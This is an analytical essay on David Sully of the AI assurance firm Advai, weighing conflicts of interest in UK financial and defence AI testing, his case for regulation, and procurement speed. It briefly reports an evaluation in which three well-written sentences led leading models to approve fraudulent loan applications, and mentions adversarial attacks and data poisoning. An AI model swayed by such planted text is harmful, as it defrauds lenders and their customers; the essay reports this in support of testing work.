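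In finance, the FCA describes Advai as providing "independent technical evidence", but it also tells firms that Advai will help them "develop, assess and deploy" their AI. These two parts of the same job are in tension, because an adviser who has helped a bank design its monitoring may be slow to conclude that the monitoring is poor. The regulator pays Advai under the contract, which helps because a bank unhappy with a finding can't cancel that fee. But the same banks are potential customers once the programme ends, and the FCA hasn't explained in its announcements what Advai may sell them, or when.

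Respondents to the FCA's consultation wanted the testing kept apart from supervision, presumably because firms will be less frank about their AI's faults if admitting them could lead to enforcement. Yet Towers counts "material intelligence" about risks among the programme's benefits to the FCA. Advai also sees these faults, so firms need to know what it passes on.

The published safeguards mostly concern fairness between suppliers. In the Arena, every model takes the same tests, and Fawcett promises an auditable trail of evidence behind each decision. These measures make it harder to favour one supplier secretly, but they would not reveal a test that was badly designed for everyone, or a commercial interest outside the platform.

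A second assessor could repeat a sample of the tests. The ministry has not announced that Deloitte, which holds the assurance lot, will check the Arena, though it might seem a natural choice. CSIS proposes a route for buying assurance that is separate from the contract for the AI system. This would keep suppliers from choosing their own examiners, but the ministry could still hire one company as both examiner and adviser unless further rules prevented it.

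Part of the difficulty is a shortage of people who can do the work. A report from Imperial College London on AI assurance in defence and security lists a lack of skills in government as one reason to hire outside testers, and skills gaps as one limit on their supply. A ministry short of experts will tend to return to the few companies it knows, and will find it harder to check their work.

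## What does Sully argue in public, and how well do the arguments hold?

A shortage of AI testers would matter more if testing became compulsory, which Sully has expected since at least 2021. That year QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, interviewed him at the London arms fair DSEI (Carruthers, 2021, *QinetiQ interviews David Sully at DSEI 2021*). In the transcript, QinetiQ's *TechWatch Live Q&A*, Sully is asked about the next five to ten years and answers that AI systems are heading for a point where "they all need to be assured and validated".

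Five years later, he looks right about defence, where the ministry's AI directive calls for fresh assurance whenever someone modifies a model. In finance, the FCA has declined to write new rules for AI.

### Would clearer rules speed up adoption?

Sully makes his fullest case for regulation in *An end to the Wild West?*, written for the start-up news site Maddyness on 12 February 2025. He argues that AI has not brought the expected gains in adoption and productivity because companies don't believe it is reliable enough, rather than because of a lack of computing power or fear of officials. In his view, managers will use AI widely only if it works and they are unlikely to be fired or fined over it. If developers won't supply more reliable AI, he argues, businesses at least need rules that set out what they will be held responsible for and how to reduce the risk. He concludes that without such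 rules, uncertainty "stifles adoption".

Sully compares AI with electricity, which he says spread once safety regulations and standard equipment had made it trustworthy. He also compares it with the internet, which grew once TCP/IP, a shared set of protocols, let separate networks exchange data. But TCP/IP is an engineering standard and doesn't settle who pays when something goes wrong. Electricity is a closer comparison, but a plug does the same job in every house, whereas a loan-checking model and a drone's vision system do different jobs and need different tests.

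Advai has acknowledged this difficulty. Carruthers (2024), in *A Look at Advai's Assurance Techniques as Listed on CDEI*, wrote that successful assurance was still "highly customised" and that standardisation was, for now, a "pipedream". Sully complains that companies hear plenty about "what" to do but nothing about "how" to do it. If Carruthers was right, a regulator would also have struggled to write the "how" for every industry.

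Neither the Maddyness article nor *From Pilot to Scale*, a guest blog Sully wrote for techUK in May 2025, contains survey or adoption figures. In the blog, he describes a "deployment paradox" in which company boards talk confidently about AI pilots but can show few systems making real decisions at scale. He cites, without naming it, an evaluation in which three well-written sentences caused leading models to approve fraudulent loan applications. He also writes that organisations using AI at scale all build testing into development. Even if they do, the testing may not explain their success, because large companies can afford both more AI and more testing.

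The FCA provides better evidence for the diagnosis. Early in 2026, Towers wrote of helping firms past "POC paralysis" (POC stands for proof of concept) and "perpetual pilots", which is almost Sully's own phrase. Respondents to the FCA's 2025 consultation said that "regulatory comfort" could make new uses of AI much less risky for firms and bring products to market sooner. Many of these firms would have to pay for any compulsory testing, so their agreement is stronger evidence than an assurance company's. However, they meant individual guidance or similar help, which a regulator can give without a new law. Banks are also expanding their use of AI without an AI rulebook. Advai itself said in November 2025 that British banks were set to more than double their use of AI within three years.

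Clear rules can also discourage adoption. In an invented example, a bank expects AI loan software to save it £1 million a year. It puts the yearly chance of a serious failure at 10%, and a failure would cost customers £20 million. The law is vague, so the bank thinks it equally likely to owe all of that or nothing. Its expected bill is 10% of £10 million, or £1 million a year, which cancels the saving. If a clear law made the bank liable for the full loss, the expected bill would rise to £2 million, twice the saving.

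Now suppose a new rule caps compensation at £2 million for any bank that has carried out approved tests. The expected bill falls to £200,000, and the bank goes ahead. A rule that makes the bank liable for the full £20 million would be just as clear, but it would raise the expected bill to £2 million, and the bank would drop the software.

The cap also leaves customers to bear up to £18 million of their own losses. With those losses included, the software is worth having only if the chance of failure is below 5%. The approved tests would therefore have to halve the risk, ignoring the cost of the tests. Sully's argument depends on testing being that effective, and neither article offers evidence that it is.

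Sully also writes that "AI reliability and control" can stand in for safety, security, responsibility and trust. This substitution is useful for a manager with a faulty chatbot, but it leaves out fairness, because software can be reliable and still reject good applicants from one district every time.

### The regulator's answer

The "pro-innovation" approach that Sully criticises leaves existing regulators to oversee AI, each in its own sector. The government set out this approach in a white paper and confirmed it in February 2024, according to the *AI follow up report*, which reviews progress on recommendations made in 2020.

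In finance, this means relying on rules that were not written for AI. According to *AI regulation in financial services*, a briefing by the law firm BCLP, the main ones are the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which makes named executives answerable for their part of the business. A bank whose software wrongly rejects a borrower can't simply blame the supplier. Sully's question about who is accountable has a fairly good answer in finance, though it is less clear how much testing an executive must be able to show.

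The FCA accepts that firms need clarity. But Towers and a colleague, Henrike Mueller, argued in 2025 that a regulator moving "too quickly or narrowly" could stifle innovation, and that the technology could soon make its rules out of date. The FCA's chief executive made a similar point in June 2026 in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026), which spoke of AI evolving faster than traditional regulation and of more collaboration with firms.

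The FCA has held to this position. In an April speech, Jessica Rusu, the regulator's chief data officer, promised "no new rules" and said the FCA would instead provide examples of good and poor practice, according to *FCA* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS. In September, Venkatramana's *Don't hold your breath for an FCA rulebook on AI* (2026) warned insurers that the rulebook they were waiting for would never come. The FCA published its examples in October. Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, its head of consumer investments, ruled out advocating a change in the law, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

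The examples supply some of the "how" that Sully asked for, and a regulator can revise them more easily than Parliament can amend a law. But they give firms less protection than a rule would, because a firm that copies good practice may still face a penalty. AI Live Testing doesn't provide that protection either, since Towers and Mueller say it will not approve or certify a model. City AM's *FCA launches 'safe space' for AI* reports Rathi's further reassurance that the regulator will act only on egregious failures, though a cautious compliance officer would want to know what counts as egregious.

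Existing rules are weakest for AI tools that may fall outside them. In October 2026 Rusu said the boundary between regulated and unregulated financial advice from AI tools was blurring, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026). Someone who asks a general chatbot where to invest their pension may not be dealing with an FCA-regulated firm, in which case good-practice examples for banks won't help them.

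The regulator had already begun to examine such cases more closely. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes 'landmark' AI review* (2026) reports that it published a review of AI in retail finance that July, after criticism from MPs. In *The FCA has finally woken up to the AI revolution*, Salem (2026) saw the review as a move away from a hands-off approach to AI agents that make financial decisions.

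Sully's argument is therefore strongest for products that the FCA doesn't regulate and for firms that don't know how much testing is enough. It is weaker as a general claim that a lack of rules is holding AI back.

Advai would gain from the change Sully wants. Maddyness identified him as the company's chief executive but didn't explain that Advai sells the "independent assurance" he was recommending. His interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people who don't share it, and the FCA's respondents provide some. Sully has also welcomed AI Live Testing, the regulator's alternative to new rules.

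### Does Britain need its own AI testers?

In DASA's April 2025 case study, Sully argued that Britain should pay to build its own assurance industry. He said that most leading AI research happens in private companies "behind closed doors rather than in universities", so testers struggle to keep up. He argued that they need public support if the country is to have "a domestic capability in AI safety". He wanted Advai to become the biggest company in the field, as "a sovereign UK entity".

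Money can pay for researchers and computers, but it doesn't make companies share their models. Even the government's AI Security Institute depends on their goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute has no legal power to require access. They write that in September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute got its access back after 17 days.

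This episode supports Sully's worry about depending on others, though British ownership would not have helped, because the models were American. Much of Advai's known work doesn't need that kind of access, because a supplier that wants a defence contract submits its model to the Arena, and a bank in AI Live Testing has its own reasons to cooperate.

Domestic ownership matters more when the test results are secret. A list of ways to blind an army's drones would be valuable to an enemy, and the British government may reasonably want a company under British law to hold it. The same reasoning hardly applies to test results for a chatbot that handles complaints.

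Five months after the case study, the government published its assurance roadmap. DSIT counted over 524 companies in the British assurance market and estimated that they added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It said this figure could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to AI adoption, which would take growth of about 30% a year. DSIT also said that third-party firms made up a relatively small part of the market and faced many barriers.

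The minister, Clark (2025), told Parliament about three commitments: a consortium to work towards an assurance profession, a framework of the skills assurers need, and an innovation fund for new methods. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the fund at £11 million. That would pay for about 36 research contracts of the size Advai won from DASA in 2022–23, which is useful to small companies but small compared with the forecast. None of these commitments requires anyone to buy assurance.

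Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reports that the consortium started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, in partnership with BCS, the professional body for computing. There was a good case for starting with standards of work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) had described assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. In such a market, buyers can't easily tell a careful test from a superficial one, and subsidies could keep both careful and superficial testers in business.

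Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the government to go further and create demand. They propose that the AI Security Institute help set requirements for "sovereign assurance" in uses such as critical national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service would then certify firms that meet them, giving public buyers a list of potential suppliers.

A steady public customer would probably be worth more to Advai than a single grant, and certification would test its claim to lead the field. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want Inspect, the institute's free evaluation software, to become an industry standard. This would make it cheaper for rivals to enter the market and could reduce demand for the testing software Advai sells.

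### Military AI, and how fast to buy it

On 26 March 2025, the day of Advai's demonstration to ministers, The Times published an article featuring Sully. Advai's *How British tech is taking frontline role in modern warfare* (2025) summarises his message as a warning about new AI-based battlefield threats, which Advai already has the "capability to defend against". The summary doesn't specify the threats or the defences. Advai's work on adversarial patterns suggests that the company understands such attacks, but doesn't prove that it can stop them.

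Sully's comments on the Strategic Defence Review, the government's long-term plan for the armed forces, are easier to assess. In June 2025 he posted what he called a "controversial thought" on LinkedIn, which Harding reported in The National (*3D-printed drones made on frontlines offer glimpse of future digital warfare*). He thought the review was limited on emerging technology because nobody can predict what AI, drones or quantum technology will look like in three years, let alone ten. He noted that generative AI had only just arrived two and a half years earlier. He wanted the ministry to write requirements that leave room for unforeseen advances, and to run procurement projects over weeks instead of quarters.

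The review was closer to this position than the criticism implies. Harding reports that it called for much closer work with small technology companies. Air Street Press' *Britain's Defence Strategy*, from a technology investor that had lobbied the review, lists a commitment to award contracts for novel capabilities in as little as three months. The review also promised to reform security clearances and the handling of intellectual property by April 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *UK defence sector opportunities arise from spring statement* (2025), the Chancellor had announced a three-month target for drones and some other military technologies in March.

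Three months is one quarter, so Sully was asking for something faster than the government's best case. The usual pace was far slower, with an average of 6.5 years for military technology projects worth more than £20 million, according to the think tank Chatham House (cited in TNW, 2025).

Sully is right that a ten-year plan can't specify next year's software. That is a reason to fix the buying process, which the review set out to do. His real disagreement with the review seems to be about whether the ministry would carry out the changes.

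The military analyst Francis Tusa gave Harding an example of the obstacles. A British firm had quickly made thousands of drones for Ukraine, but when the British forces wanted them, the firm received a 400-page request for a quotation and an 800-page request for information. Tusa also described an AI company with a turnover of £5 million that the ministry would not trust with a £100 million contract. The paperwork is hard to defend, but the ministry's caution about a contract 20 times the company's annual turnover is more reasonable, because the armed forces would suffer if the company failed halfway through.

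Sully wanted procurement officials to accept the kind of risk that the armed forces take in "split-second, life-and-death operational decisions". But buyers usually have time to gather more evidence, unlike a commander under fire, and a bad purchase can put the same fault into every unit that uses it. Advai's business is supposed to ease this conflict between speed and evidence by making tests quick. The drone-swarm competition on the AI Model Arena gave suppliers 26 days for the first stage, which fits Sully's call for timescales of weeks, though the final stage will not begin until 2027.

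His doubts about delivery were still common a year later. When the government announced the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, Coulter (2026) found defence founders and investors worried about slow procurement in *Can the UK roll out military AI at startup speed?*. The Defence Investment Plan followed on 30 June 2026. According to *The UK DIP Shows why the tech sector matters* (Hitchcock and Stone, 2026), the plan emphasised AI and autonomy but never mentioned start-ups directly.

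### Talks and interviews

Sully's early audiences were mostly technical. In October 2021 he and Damian Ruck, Advai's chief researcher, spoke at City, University of London (2021), about explainability, adversarial attacks and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). According to the university's notice, he had negotiated at the United Nations as a diplomat. Carruthers's summary of the 2022 podcast says Sully drew attention to AI failure rates that "nobody likes to talk about", but it gives no figure for them. Much of the conversation was about hiring and running data science teams.

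After judging techUK's start-up contest in 2023, he turned more to business and finance. He spoke at ISG's AI event for businesses in 2024 and at Alpha Events' FinTech Connect 2025 in London. An undated Singapore FinTech Festival page also lists him for an invitation-only roundtable. Advai's list of media mentions stops in December 2025, and there appears to be no public record of a talk or interview by Sully in 2026.

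There also appears to be no public statement by Sully on loss of human control over AI or on superintelligence.
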